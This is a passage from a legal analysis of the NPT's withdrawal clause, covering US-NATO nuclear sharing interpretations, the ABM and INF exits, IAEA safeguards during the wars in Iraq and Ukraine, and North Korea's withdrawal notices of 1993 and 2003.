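America's NATO allies wanted to know whether their nuclear sharing arrangements could continue under the NPT. Under these arrangements, the United States keeps nuclear weapons in Europe and allied forces train to deliver them. Article I of the NPT bars the nuclear powers from handing over such weapons, and Article II bars the treaty's other members from receiving them. The United States answered that the treaty would "no longer be controlling" after a decision to go to war. That answer concerned NATO's nuclear sharing, but if it applied to every war, a state that was fighting one would not need to withdraw.

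In January 1967 American and West German officials went through a list of twelve questions about the draft treaty. Washington cut the list to four, sent its answers to the NATO allies on 4 April and gave them to the Soviet delegation in Geneva on 28 April. The text is in an annex to Alberque (2017), *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. The third question was whether the treaty prohibited deploying American-controlled weapons on the territory of non-nuclear allies. According to the answer, the treaty did not deal with this, because no transfer took place "unless and until a decision were made to go to war".

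The answer did not specify whose decision it meant or how large the war had to be. Alberque describes the earlier understanding with West Germany as covering "general war", which suggests a conflict between the two alliances rather than just any exchange of fire.

US officials wanted what they called "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction". Rusk reasoned that the United States would be in a strong position if the Soviets did not dispute a public American interpretation. The Soviet delegation received the paper without comment. According to a 1967 US briefing paper held by the National Security Archive, the Soviets understood the American interpretations but could not be expected to endorse NATO's arrangements in public.

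Since 2014 Russia has argued that nuclear sharing violates Articles I and II, a dispute covered in PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025). The Soviet Union had the American answers fourteen months before the treaty opened for signature, and its silence in 1967 weakens Russia's complaint. That silence counts for much less against countries outside the two alliances, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party's statement forms part of a treaty's context only if the other parties accepted it as related to the treaty. The answers became public during Senate hearings on 9 July 1968, eight days after Iran signed the treaty but before it ratified in 1970.

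The American answer, which an attacked state might like to cite against the United States, did not concern inspections. Rusk's view that war could be a ground for withdrawal also implies that the treaty would still bind a state when war broke out, since otherwise there would be nothing to withdraw from.

### Who decides whether the conditions are met

The more widely held view is that the withdrawing state alone decides whether events justify withdrawal. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone*, bases this on the clause's wording, which describes withdrawal as a right, makes it depend on what the state "decides", and refers to the events that the state "regards" as having endangered it. The treaty sets up no body to review the decision. The only legal limit Evans finds is good faith, the general duty to perform treaties honestly, which here means that the stated reason must not be a pretext.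 The United States took a similar position in a 2007 paper for an NPT meeting, arguing that the treaty conveys "no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if other countries find the reasons frivolous.

Bunn and Timerbaev disagree, concluding that the Security Council could delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatened the peace. They point out that the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal in conformity with a treaty's own provisions, and they infer from the duty to state reasons that others may judge whether the reasons are adequate. They also cite a 1968 exchange in Geneva. In February Brazil asked why the Council should have any part in withdrawal from a treaty. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. In March the Soviet delegate added that receiving reasons directly from the departing state would help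 the Council do its work. In Bunn and Timerbaev's view, the three months' notice would give the Council time to act. Bunn and Rhinelander see the same purpose in the notice requirement in *NPT Withdrawal*.

The replies to Brazil show that the drafters expected the Council to examine a withdrawal and perhaps respond, but not that a withdrawal is invalid if the Council dislikes the reasons. The Council's authority to act against threats to peace comes from the UN Charter, so it does not depend on Article X mentioning the Council. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council may judge the grounds but may not veto the exit, and this reading best fits the text and the drafting record. A state with poor reasons could therefore leave the NPT and still be bound by a Council order that imposed much the same duties.

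Outsiders can assess whether events are related to the treaty's subject matter more easily than they can assess good faith, because they don't have to guess at motives. A government that left the NPT over a fishing dispute, for example, would have trouble showing that the clause gave it the right to do so. But the clause can be read in two ways. "If it decides" may cover the whole sentence, so that the state also judges whether the events are related to the treaty. Or the link may be a fact about the events that must hold before the state's decision counts. Britain, Russia and the United States, the governments that keep the treaty's records, seem to have taken the second reading in 1993, when they questioned whether North Korea's grounds related to the subject matter. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, says later proposals to settle such questions have "languished".

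### The American exits from the ABM and INF treaties

Evans tests the clause by looking at two American withdrawals from treaties with similar exit clauses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its exit clause required six months' notice and a statement of extraordinary events, but did not involve the Security Council. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002.

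The American note cited the end of the Soviet Union, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and other countries' development of long-range missiles, but did not describe any of these as extraordinary. Evans reviews two criticisms. The legal scholar Elizabeth Penney thought the Soviet collapse had happened too long before 2001 to be a good-faith reason, although newer threats might be. Christer Ahlström, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that the spread of weapons fell outside the subject of a treaty about missile defences. Evans answers, reasonably, that a country facing new missiles has a reason to want the defences that the treaty restricted. Russia did not contest the validity of the American reasons, but responded by abandoning START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had not yet taken effect.

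The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, arguing that Russia had deployed a prohibited missile, the 9M729. Britain and NATO's secretary general supported the United States. Russia denied the breach and said the Americans had long wanted to leave the treaty, while China accused them of seeking a military advantage. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Less than three weeks later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. Russia called the test proof of bad faith, but the withdrawal remained in effect.

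Evans infers that withdrawal under these clauses is "purely subjective" in practice, and that no state has challenged this. The second claim is slightly overstated, because Russia complained of bad faith in 2019, which implies that it thought the United States had some standard to meet. The only parties to both treaties were also the United States, Russia and some other former Soviet republics, and Evans suggests that Russia tolerated the end of the INF Treaty partly because the treaty no longer served its interests. Russia's acquiescence is therefore weak evidence about the NPT, which has some 190 members, most of which want the others to stay. Bunn and Timerbaev reject the comparison with the ABM Treaty because that treaty gave the Security Council no role.

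The two cases are more useful as evidence of what the United States considers sufficient grounds for leaving a treaty. It left one over the general spread of missiles, so it would find it awkward to argue that a country whose nuclear plants had been bombed lacked sufficient grounds to leave the NPT.

### Whether an attack on inspected sites qualifies

*Extraordinary events.* An extraordinary event is ordinarily one that goes beyond what is usual. Evans discusses a stricter view, which requires the event to have been unforeseeable, or foreseeable but very unlikely. A state that had lived under threat of air strikes for years could have difficulty meeting this test, especially as Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Evans rejects the test because many governments at the negotiations accepted another party's breach as a possible ground for withdrawal, and anyone who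 signs a treaty can foresee a breach. After the US killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Evans found it "counterintuitive" to deny that an actual use of force was extraordinary when North Korea had cited military exercises as a ground for withdrawal.

The weak point in the case Evans made for Iran in 2021 was the link to the treaty's subject matter. Evans doubted whether economic sanctions were related to the NPT, and could connect the Soleimani strike to it only by reading the treaty's subject broadly as security. Strikes on an inspected enrichment plant are much easier to connect, since the treaty both requires the inspections and protects peaceful nuclear work. Bunn and Timerbaev dismissed North Korea's complaint about military exercises because the exercises did not involve nuclear weapons or relate to preventing their spread. That objection hardly applies to an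 attack whose stated purpose is to stop a country from building a bomb.

The withdrawal clause refers to events, not breaches, so an attack on nuclear sites does not have to violate the NPT to qualify. The treaty contains no promise to refrain from such attacks, though they may violate the UN Charter. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the negotiators had in mind acts by countries outside the treaty as well as violations by members, so the clause does not exclude Israel's strikes just because Israel is not a party.

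Scholars generally take "supreme interests" to mean a country's security. In JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (June 2025), law professor Ali Khan called an attack by two nuclear-armed allies "the ultimate jeopardy a country can face" and concluded that Iran could lawfully leave the treaty. A limited raid on a minor laboratory would make a weaker case for withdrawal, but the state's own assessment would still matter most.

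The clause also requires that the events "have jeopardized" those interests. A strike that has already happened meets this condition, but the fear of another is less certain to meet it, since the drafters did not adopt the wording proposed by Brazil ("may affect") or Nigeria ("likely to jeopardize"). A careful state would therefore base its notice on the completed attack and mention further threats only as supporting evidence.

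An attacked state's case for withdrawal is most open to challenge on good faith. If the state was already hiding nuclear work, others will suspect that it is using the attack as an excuse. Evans thought that an Iranian withdrawal in 2021 would be defensible partly because Iran had not violated Article II, which Evans reads narrowly as a ban on physically making a weapon. Evans acknowledged Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement, and the Board's finding of June 2025 makes them harder to discount. But a state with a poor record can still have suffered a real attack, and Article X does not limit withdrawal to states in good standing. Delay could also weaken a state's case, if one accepts Penney's objection to old events. That objection would have had little force against the withdrawal bill that a member of Iran's parliament introduced on 28 March 2026, a month after a new round of American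 and Israeli strikes began (Flatoff, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*).

### Whether a state at war could skip the three months

The NPT's three-month notice period is long for a country under bombardment, and the country's safeguards agreement applies throughout. Article 9 of the International Law Commission's articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties might seem to offer a faster exit, because notice under it takes effect on receipt.

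There is some support for treating war as a separate ground for leaving the NPT. According to Evans, the lawyers Daniel Joyner and Marco Roscini hold that the general grounds for ending treaties remain available to NPT members so long as Article X does not contradict them. Others give a treaty's own exit clause priority over the general rules. Even if Joyner and Roscini are right, the Commission's Article 9 only regulates how a state gives notice. The right to leave would have to come from the Commission's test in Articles 3 to 7, which favours the NPT's survival in wartime. The Commission's rule on self-defence allows a state at most to suspend the treaty. A state cannot combine the easy, self-judged grounds in Article X with the faster timetable in Article 9.

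The drafting history also suggests that the notice period applies in wartime. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk expected that war might cause a state to withdraw, yet the treaty has a single notice period with no exception for war.

Withdrawal under Article 9 would probably also be slower than under Article X. With so many parties to the treaty, at least one would almost certainly object, and an objection leaves the right to withdraw unresolved. Under Article X, withdrawal takes effect after three months even if other parties protest. If Zrilič is right that the notice procedure in Article 9 is not customary law, the state could not rely on that procedure's rule about receipt.

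A better argument for a quick exit is that short notice does not make a withdrawal void. Evans cites two scholars who take this view, Masahiko Asada and Frederic Kirgis, and finds Asada convincing. Asada argues that withdrawal is an exercise of sovereignty, so a state that breaks the notice rule has still left, though it owes some form of reparation. Kirgis reads the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition. But a state could then announce its withdrawal and expel the inspectors on the same day, which would leave the other parties and the Security Council no time to respond.

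A less drastic solution is to treat short notice as valid, with the withdrawal taking effect after the full three months. Bunn and Timerbaev record that some observers took this view of North Korea's one-day notice in 2003. It preserves both the right to leave and the waiting period. A state that shut out inspectors on the first day would be in breach of its safeguards agreement until the period ended.

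## Iraq and Ukraine: states at war that kept their safeguards agreements

When Iraq went to war in 1980 and Ukraine in 2022, both had IAEA safeguards agreements in force and nuclear sites within reach of enemy fire. The International Law Commission's principle that war does not automatically suspend a treaty covers these agreements only by analogy, so how governments and the agency acted in earlier wars is important evidence. Fighting interrupted inspections in both countries, but neither government appears to have argued that the fighting ended its duty to accept them.

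### Inspections in Iraq during the war with Iran

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970, and inspectors had been visiting since 1973. All the facilities they checked were at Tuwaitha, a research centre about 25 km from Baghdad. A Soviet-built reactor had run there since 1967, and French firms were building two more, Tammuz-1 (better known as Osirak) and the much smaller Tammuz-2. In June 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, and inspectors counted and measured the fuel when it arrived.

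War with Iran broke out in September, and aircraft bombed Tuwaitha that month. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, later blamed Israel for two raids on 27 September, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981). *Armed Israeli aggression against the Iraqi nuclear installations and its grave consequences* (1983), a United Nations study by six outside experts, attributes the attack to Iranian aircraft. Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, writes in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that the bombs did little damage, but that Iraq restricted access to the site and imposed a blackout.

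Critics of the IAEA claimed that in November 1980 Iraq declared itself "unable to accept inspectors" because of the war, and that the agency could do nothing about it. The IAEA gave its own account in a December 1981 briefing paper, which the United Nations study reprints. According to this paper, the agency telexed Baghdad to ask about the nuclear material and access. Iraq replied that all the material was intact and accounted for, and that it would advise the agency when inspections could safely resume. The IAEA answered that it was up to the agency to decide whether the risks of an inspection were acceptable. Iraq agreed, and inspectors returned on 18 January 1981.

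The inspectors worked at night and could use only strong flashlights in rooms where the large windows had not been blacked out. Gruemm reports that they still identified all the French fuel, which was under water in a channel, and accounted for the stores of natural and depleted uranium.

Nearly seven months had passed since inspectors last saw the French fuel. The IAEA had planned only two or three inspections a year as long as the fuel amounted to less than half a significant quantity, so the war delayed one visit by about three months at most.

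The IAEA wrote its account after the Israeli raid of June 1981, when its reputation was at stake. Its officials were campaigning to answer Israeli criticism, according to the archive note published with the IAEA's *Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre, 7 June 1981* (1981). But the two versions differ more on the facts than on the law. The critics accused Iraq of using the war as an excuse for delay, not of claiming that the agreement was suspended. The record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) shows that the agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, told the Council on 19 June that safeguards had been "satisfactorily applied to date, including during the period of armed conflict with Iran".

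Iraq's first reply would have let Iraq decide when conditions were safe enough for inspections. The IAEA rejected this, and its briefing paper stated broadly that the timing of inspections "rests entirely with IAEA". The standard safeguards agreement gives the state slightly more leeway, because its clause on "unusual circumstances" allows limits on access by arrangement with the agency. The November 1980 exchange ended much as that clause provides, with a temporary restriction followed by an agreed visit.

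### Iraq after the Israeli raid

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Tammuz-1. The IAEA brought forward an inspection it had scheduled for the end of the month. When inspectors reached Tuwaitha on 18 June, suspected unexploded bombs kept them away from the damaged building where the fuel was stored. According to Eklund, Iraq offered them access anyway if they signed a waiver freeing the Iraqi government of all responsibility. The inspectors were not in a position to sign, so they did not enter the building.

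On 9 November Iraq told the IAEA that it had removed the bombs and some damaged radioactive sources. A French and a Soviet inspector arrived six days later and found all 39 French fuel assemblies, 38 of them in the pool of Tammuz-2, which the raid had not hit. Iraqi officials also invited them to see a store of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate not yet subject to full inspection. Before this visit, inspectors had not checked the French fuel for almost ten months, so they were kept from it for longer in 1981 than after the war with Iran began.

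Iraq also stayed in the NPT. It could have made a respectable case for leaving under the clause on extraordinary events, since a country outside the treaty had just bombed a reactor under inspection. Some Israelis had expected Iraq to leave. Gruemm quotes the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who told an Austrian magazine that safeguards were "good and reasonable" while a country respected them, but that the country could withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice.

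Iraq seems never to have explained publicly why it stayed in the treaty. When Hammadi addressed the Security Council five days after the raid, he soon turned to Israel's nuclear programme. The most likely reason is that membership was useful. A U.S. State Department (1981) report describes how Baghdad persuaded the IAEA's Board of Governors to condemn Israel strongly within days of the attack. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", and the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its members, suspended technical assistance to Israel. Iraq's best argument throughout was that it had joined the treaty and passed its inspections, while Israel had not joined. Iraq would have lost much of that advantage by leaving.

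The United Nations experts saw a wider danger. States accept limits on their sovereignty in return for certain benefits, they reasoned, and a state that kept its side of the bargain but received no protection might conclude that "a legally ordered society is not a feasible option". They thought that international condemnation of the raid had prevented a loss of confidence in the NPT and safeguards. (Their study is openly hostile to Israel, and its American member, Charles Van Doren, changed his vote from approval to abstention three days after the group adopted it.)

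Iraq also had a less creditable reason to stay in the treaty, because membership could provide cover for secret work. The raid and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms and drove its programme underground, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). The newspaper also describes a classified assessment in which State Department analysts correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, writes that Iraq apparently turned to producing highly enriched uranium after losing the reactor. Training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory, traces every part of the weapons programme to Tuwaitha, a site with hundreds of buildings where inspectors had access to only four locations.

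Iraq behaved worse in its next war. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein planned to build a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium that was under safeguards, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. At the height of the bombing in 1991, Iraq moved irradiated uranium out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. Its staff then readily showed inspectors where it was, as the IAEA Bulletin (1992) records.

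Iraq is therefore better evidence of what a government at war thought it could say in public than of a state feeling bound by its safeguards agreement. Iraq hid its nuclear work, which it would have had less need to do if it believed that war had released it from inspections.

### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994 as a state without nuclear weapons, and its safeguards agreement has been in force since 1998. It also has an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA applies safeguards at 35 Ukrainian nuclear facilities and more than a dozen smaller locations.

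Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. The next day Ukraine sent the IAEA a special report on the Chornobyl site, stating that it had "lost control over nuclear material" there because of the occupation. It sent a second report on 4 March about all the facilities at the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant, and a third on 5 July about three smaller locations in the south-east. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) summarises all three reports.

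Ukraine made these reports under Article 68 of its agreement, the same special-report clause that Iran's agreement contains. The uranium fuel may still have been where Ukrainian operators had left it, behind Russian lines. Ukraine nevertheless treated its loss of control as something it had to report, and it fulfilled its duty to tell the agency where it could no longer guarantee access.

Ukraine could have pleaded force majeure for the occupied sites or argued that the occupation had suspended its obligations there. Neither argument appears in the IAEA's account, and Ukraine had little need of one because the agency was not accusing it of a breach. A force majeure plea would have been narrower than a claim of suspension, because it would have excused particular failures while they were unavoidable and left the agreement in operation.

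Inspections have continued outside the occupied areas in difficult conditions. Between June and August 2025, inspectors checked physical inventories at several facilities and verified spent fuel that Ukraine was moving from two power plants to a central store at Chornobyl. Cameras, seals and unattended monitors sent their data to Vienna without failure. The agency also keeps staff at all five of Ukraine's nuclear power sites, mainly to reduce the risk of an accident, and usually includes safeguards inspectors among them. These teams regularly have to take shelter during air-raid alarms.

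Zaporizhzhya is the hardest case because Russia controls the plant and claims to own it. The IAEA's General Conference maintains that Ukraine's safeguards agreement still applies. In September 2023 it called for the plant's return to Ukraine so that the agency could apply safeguards there "in accordance with Ukraine's comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol". A year later it asked Russia to give the agency's team full and timely access until the plant was returned. Inspectors depend on Russia to reach the plant, even though it legally remains under Ukraine's agreement.

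That dependence has caused repeated trouble. In June 2025 Britain's ambassador to the agency complained that staff in its latest rotation at the plant had been forced to travel through Russia and occupied territory (Kitsell (2025), in *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine*). The following month the team asked to see a training centre at the plant after a report of a drone attack, but did not get permission. Most of these restrictions hamper the agency's safety work, but the same teams often carry out safeguards checks.

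The IAEA's yearly conclusions about Ukraine reflect the gaps in its access. For states with an additional protocol, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, which requires finding no sign of undeclared material or activities. Otherwise, it may conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. For 2024, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and the narrower one for 61 others with a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

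The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) says that Ukraine received a safeguards conclusion from the IAEA for 2025 but "again" did not receive the broader conclusion. It attributes this gap to conditions outside Ukraine's control, which prevented the agency from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared earlier. The IAEA found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. The EU supports Ukraine in the war and has an interest in stressing that Ukraine is not to blame, but the agency's decision to draw a conclusion at all suggests that it takes a similar view.

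In September 2026 the agency was still present in Ukraine and reporting on safeguards there. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) thanked it for doing so and warned that Russian attacks continued to endanger the inspections.

### What two cases can support

In Iraq and Ukraine, inspectors stayed away from particular places because of bombs, occupation or the lack of safe passage. These obstacles affect only the places they block, and inspections can resume once they are gone. A claim that the duty to accept safeguards has lapsed, such as Iran's claim of legal suspension since 2025, would also cover undamaged plants and written reports, and the state might decide for itself when to resume compliance. Iraq came closest to this position in November 1980 by proposing to tell the IAEA when inspections could restart, but it gave way as soon as the agency objected.

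This practice helps somewhat in interpreting safeguards agreements. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way parties apply a treaty counts towards its meaning if it shows that they agree on how to read it. Iraq and the IAEA showed that they both read their agreement as operating in wartime when they arranged the January 1981 visit. Ukraine and the agency have shown the same understanding of their agreement since 2022. Iran's agreement is a separate treaty, so neither example binds Iran, but all three agreements follow the same model and the IAEA is a party to each.

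It is hard to derive a rule of customary law from the conduct of two countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024. Few of them have had nuclear sites attacked, so a larger body of practice may not exist. Both governments also had reasons to cooperate other than a sense of legal duty. Iraq wanted more French fuel and diplomatic support against Israel. Ukraine wants international staff at its power plants, where their presence may make an accident less likely.

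The attacks also differed in purpose. Israel's raid on Tuwaitha is closer to the attacks on Iran than Russia's invasion of Ukraine is, because its target was an inspected site and its stated aim was to prevent a bomb. Russia did not invade Ukraine to destroy a uranium stockpile that inspectors were measuring, and Ukraine has no obvious reason to fear that inspectors' findings will lead to another strike. Iraq let inspectors return within two weeks of the Tuwaitha raid and gave them full access to the fuel after five months. Iraq is therefore a better precedent than Ukraine against a right to suspend inspections, even though it went on to deceive the inspectors for years.

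## North Korea's notices of withdrawal in 1993 and 2003

Iraq and Ukraine kept their safeguards agreements while enemy forces bombed or occupied their nuclear sites. North Korea was not under attack when it gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, then lifted the suspension in January 2003 and said that only the remaining day had to pass. No other state has announced its withdrawal, and the treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea left.

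North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear assistance, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). Its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared some plutonium, which it said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so inspectors can test such a claim by comparing the plutonium with the leftover waste and the fuel's history. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes inconsistencies among the three. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, whether grams or kilograms.

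North Korea had an innocent explanation for each mismatch, which its UN ambassador later circulated to NPT members (Pak (1995), in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*). It claimed that the inspectors had used average figures for fuel rods that were damaged, and that its scientists had poured liquid from a 1975 plutonium experiment into the waste tank.

The IAEA wanted to check two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Its officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. They later received information that it had another level below ground. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, requested access to both sites under the rules on special inspections. The Board of Governors declared on 25 February that access was "essential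 and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

### The "semi-war" and the first notice

North Korea first responded by citing a military emergency. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint exercise they had suspended before the inspections began. North Korea's supreme commander declared a state of "semi-war" from 9 March. The next day the atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, wrote to Blix that in these circumstances his government had to "reserve consideration" of receiving the inspectors.

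Blix answered the same day that this "cannot impede the implementation of the safeguards agreement". The exchange is a useful precedent for the first legal question about war, because the IAEA took the same position towards Iran in 2025. The precedent is limited because North Korea was mobilising, not fighting, and Choi asked for a delay without claiming that the agreement had lapsed.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It cited the Team Spirit military exercise, which it called "a nuclear war rehearsal", and the IAEA Board's demand for a special inspection of sites that North Korea described as military and unrelated to nuclear work. It said its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA's staff became impartial again.

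The second ground depended on the Korean War being unfinished, since it had stopped in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty. The statement does not mention the armistice, but it calls the United States "a belligerent party" and describes Korea as still divided and under nuclear threat. The IAEA had used American intelligence, including satellite photographs, to choose the sites. North Korea therefore argued that admitting the inspectors would legitimise spying by a country it was still at war with, and that the Americans would "demand the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow". It went further in the 1995 letter, saying that the installations at Yongbyon defended the nuclear plants and that opening them would amount to disarming itself.

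The armistice gave North Korea reason to worry about what an enemy might learn from inspections, but it was a poor reason to refuse access altogether. North Korea had signed its safeguards agreement in January 1992, when the armistice was already 38 years old, and the agreement contains no exemption for military sites. Blix told Choi that military status "in no way immunizes" a place from inspection. He also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still do their work and take samples. The armistice was a good reason for North Korea to accept that offer.

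The second ground is also somewhat circular. The IAEA asked for the inspection because of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, and North Korea then cited the request as the extraordinary event that justified leaving. If a demand to comply with the treaty were enough to justify withdrawal, any government that inspectors caught hiding material could cite the discovery as grounds to leave.

### How the IAEA and the Security Council responded

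On the day of the announcement, Blix wrote to Choi that the safeguards agreement would stay in force until a withdrawal took effect, three months after notice. North Korea replied on 16 March that it could not receive inspectors. The Board confirmed two days later that the agreement still applied, and on 1 April it found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Board made this finding during the notice period, so giving notice did not protect North Korea from the consequences of refusing inspections.

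Also on 1 April, Russia, Britain and the United States, the three governments that keep the treaty's records, replied to the withdrawal announcement. Their ambassadors circulated the reply at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993), in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*). The three governments questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. They reminded North Korea that, as a member of the treaty, it had received security assurances from them concerning nuclear weapons. They also urged it to retract the announcement and maintained that its safeguards obligations remained in force.

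In their joint statement, the three governments questioned North Korea's grounds for withdrawal but did not declare the notice invalid or claim a right to reject it. Evans cites two legal scholars, Guido den Dekker and Tom Coppen, for the view that no state has challenged the legality of those grounds. That view is hard to reconcile with the joint statement unless "challenged" means rejected outright.

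On 11 May 1993 the Security Council adopted resolution 825, calling on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its obligations under the treaty and its safeguards agreement. The Council noted the three governments' statement but did not assess North Korea's grounds for withdrawing. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, most members were ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and refrain from making nuclear weapons, but China would not agree. The Council therefore called for inspections without requiring them. China and Pakistan still abstained, and North Korea refused to allow the inspections the Council wanted.

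*The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) lists steps the UN Security Council could have ordered North Korea to take: stop concealing its activities, give up weapons-related equipment, or remain a party to the treaty until the dispute was over. China wanted the United States to negotiate, and American talks with North Korea soon replaced action by the Council.

### A withdrawal on hold

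On 11 June, a day before the notice would have taken effect, North Korea and the United States issued a joint statement. It recorded North Korea's unilateral decision to suspend "the effectuation of its withdrawal" for as long as the country saw fit. The suspension was unusual because it paused North Korea's exit from the treaty rather than its duties under it.

North Korea claimed a "unique status" in which it owed the IAEA less than other members did. In May and August 1993 it let inspectors in to service their monitoring equipment, and it later accepted visits for what it called "continuity of safeguards". Pak's letter describes these visits as a goodwill gesture that followed from a promise to the United States, rather than a duty under the safeguards agreement. In 1994 North Korea cited its unique status to justify unloading fuel from its reactor on terms the agency opposed.

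The IAEA continued to treat the whole agreement as binding. Britain took a similar position. Douglas Hogg, a foreign office minister, told parliament in May 1994 that North Korea had "suspended its intention to withdraw", according to Hansard's *North Korea*, and urged it to comply fully and to affirm a permanent commitment to the treaty. He accepted that there had been a suspension, but not that it had reduced North Korea's obligations. North Korea also left the IAEA in 1994. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that this did not end the safeguards agreement, because the agreement depends on membership of the NPT and not of the agency.

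North Korea had some reason to fear an attack in these years. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the United States was preparing to strike the country's reactor and plutonium plant, but stopped after former President Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung. (They place this meeting before North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal, but Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, a year after the suspension.) The talks that followed Carter's visit produced the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme and remain a party to the NPT, and the United States promised two power reactors, fuel oil and assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons.

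### The statement of 10 January 2003

The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002. In October, American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret weapons programme, which North Korea later denied. Fuel oil shipments to North Korea stopped. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and on 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board called on it to readmit them.

Four days later North Korea announced the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal and declared itself free of its safeguards agreement (KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003)). It justified this mainly by saying it feared the United States, which had placed it in an "axis of evil" and, it alleged, had singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also complained of threats of a blockade and "military punishment", the end of the oil shipments, and two IAEA resolutions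 that it believed the United States had instigated. It called withdrawal a "legitimate self-defensive measure", denied any intention of making nuclear weapons, and offered to prove this through inspections arranged with the United States alone.

North Korea also wrote to the Security Council and the other NPT members. It argued that it had already served almost all of its notice period in 1993, so it did not need to give new notice and the withdrawal would take effect the next day. The statement gives reasons for the withdrawal at length. This contradicts Bunn and Rhinelander's inference, in their article on the Council's role, that North Korea saw no need to give reasons in 2003 because it was only ending the earlier suspension.

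The UN Secretary-General said that no party had withdrawn from the treaty in its 33 years. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, published the response. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then head of the IAEA, called on North Korea to reverse its decision to withdraw.

### Can a state resume a suspended notice?

The NPT has no rule on suspending a notice of withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to revoke such a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending one. North Korea could argue that a state free to revoke its notice may take the smaller step of delaying its effect. It could add that Article X requires three months' notice, and that by 2003 the other parties had received almost ten years' warning. The United States had also joined the statement recording the suspension.

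The case against North Korea is stronger. Article X requires notice to every other party and the Security Council, and a statement agreed with one government could not change what the rest were entitled to receive. North Korea also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party, which counts against the claim that its 1993 notice was still pending. The most damaging evidence is that its 2003 statement relied on American policies of 2002. A notice has to identify the events behind the withdrawal, and the 1993 notice could not have mentioned those policies. In substance, North Korea was giving new notice for new reasons, which should have started a new three-month period.

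The other readings of the suspension have odd results. If a state could pause the notice period with one day left, any member could give notice, suspend it, and keep the option of leaving on one day's notice indefinitely. If the suspension had no legal effect, North Korea would have left the treaty on 12 June 1993, but neither North Korea nor the IAEA acted as if it had.

According to du Preez and Potter, most observers therefore dated the withdrawal from 10 April 2003, three months after the new announcement. On that date's reckoning, the safeguards agreement was still in force on 12 February, when the IAEA's Board found North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council again. North Korea calculated that its withdrawal took effect on 11 January, which would have ended the agreement before the Board acted but would not have excused the expulsion of the inspectors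 in December 2002.

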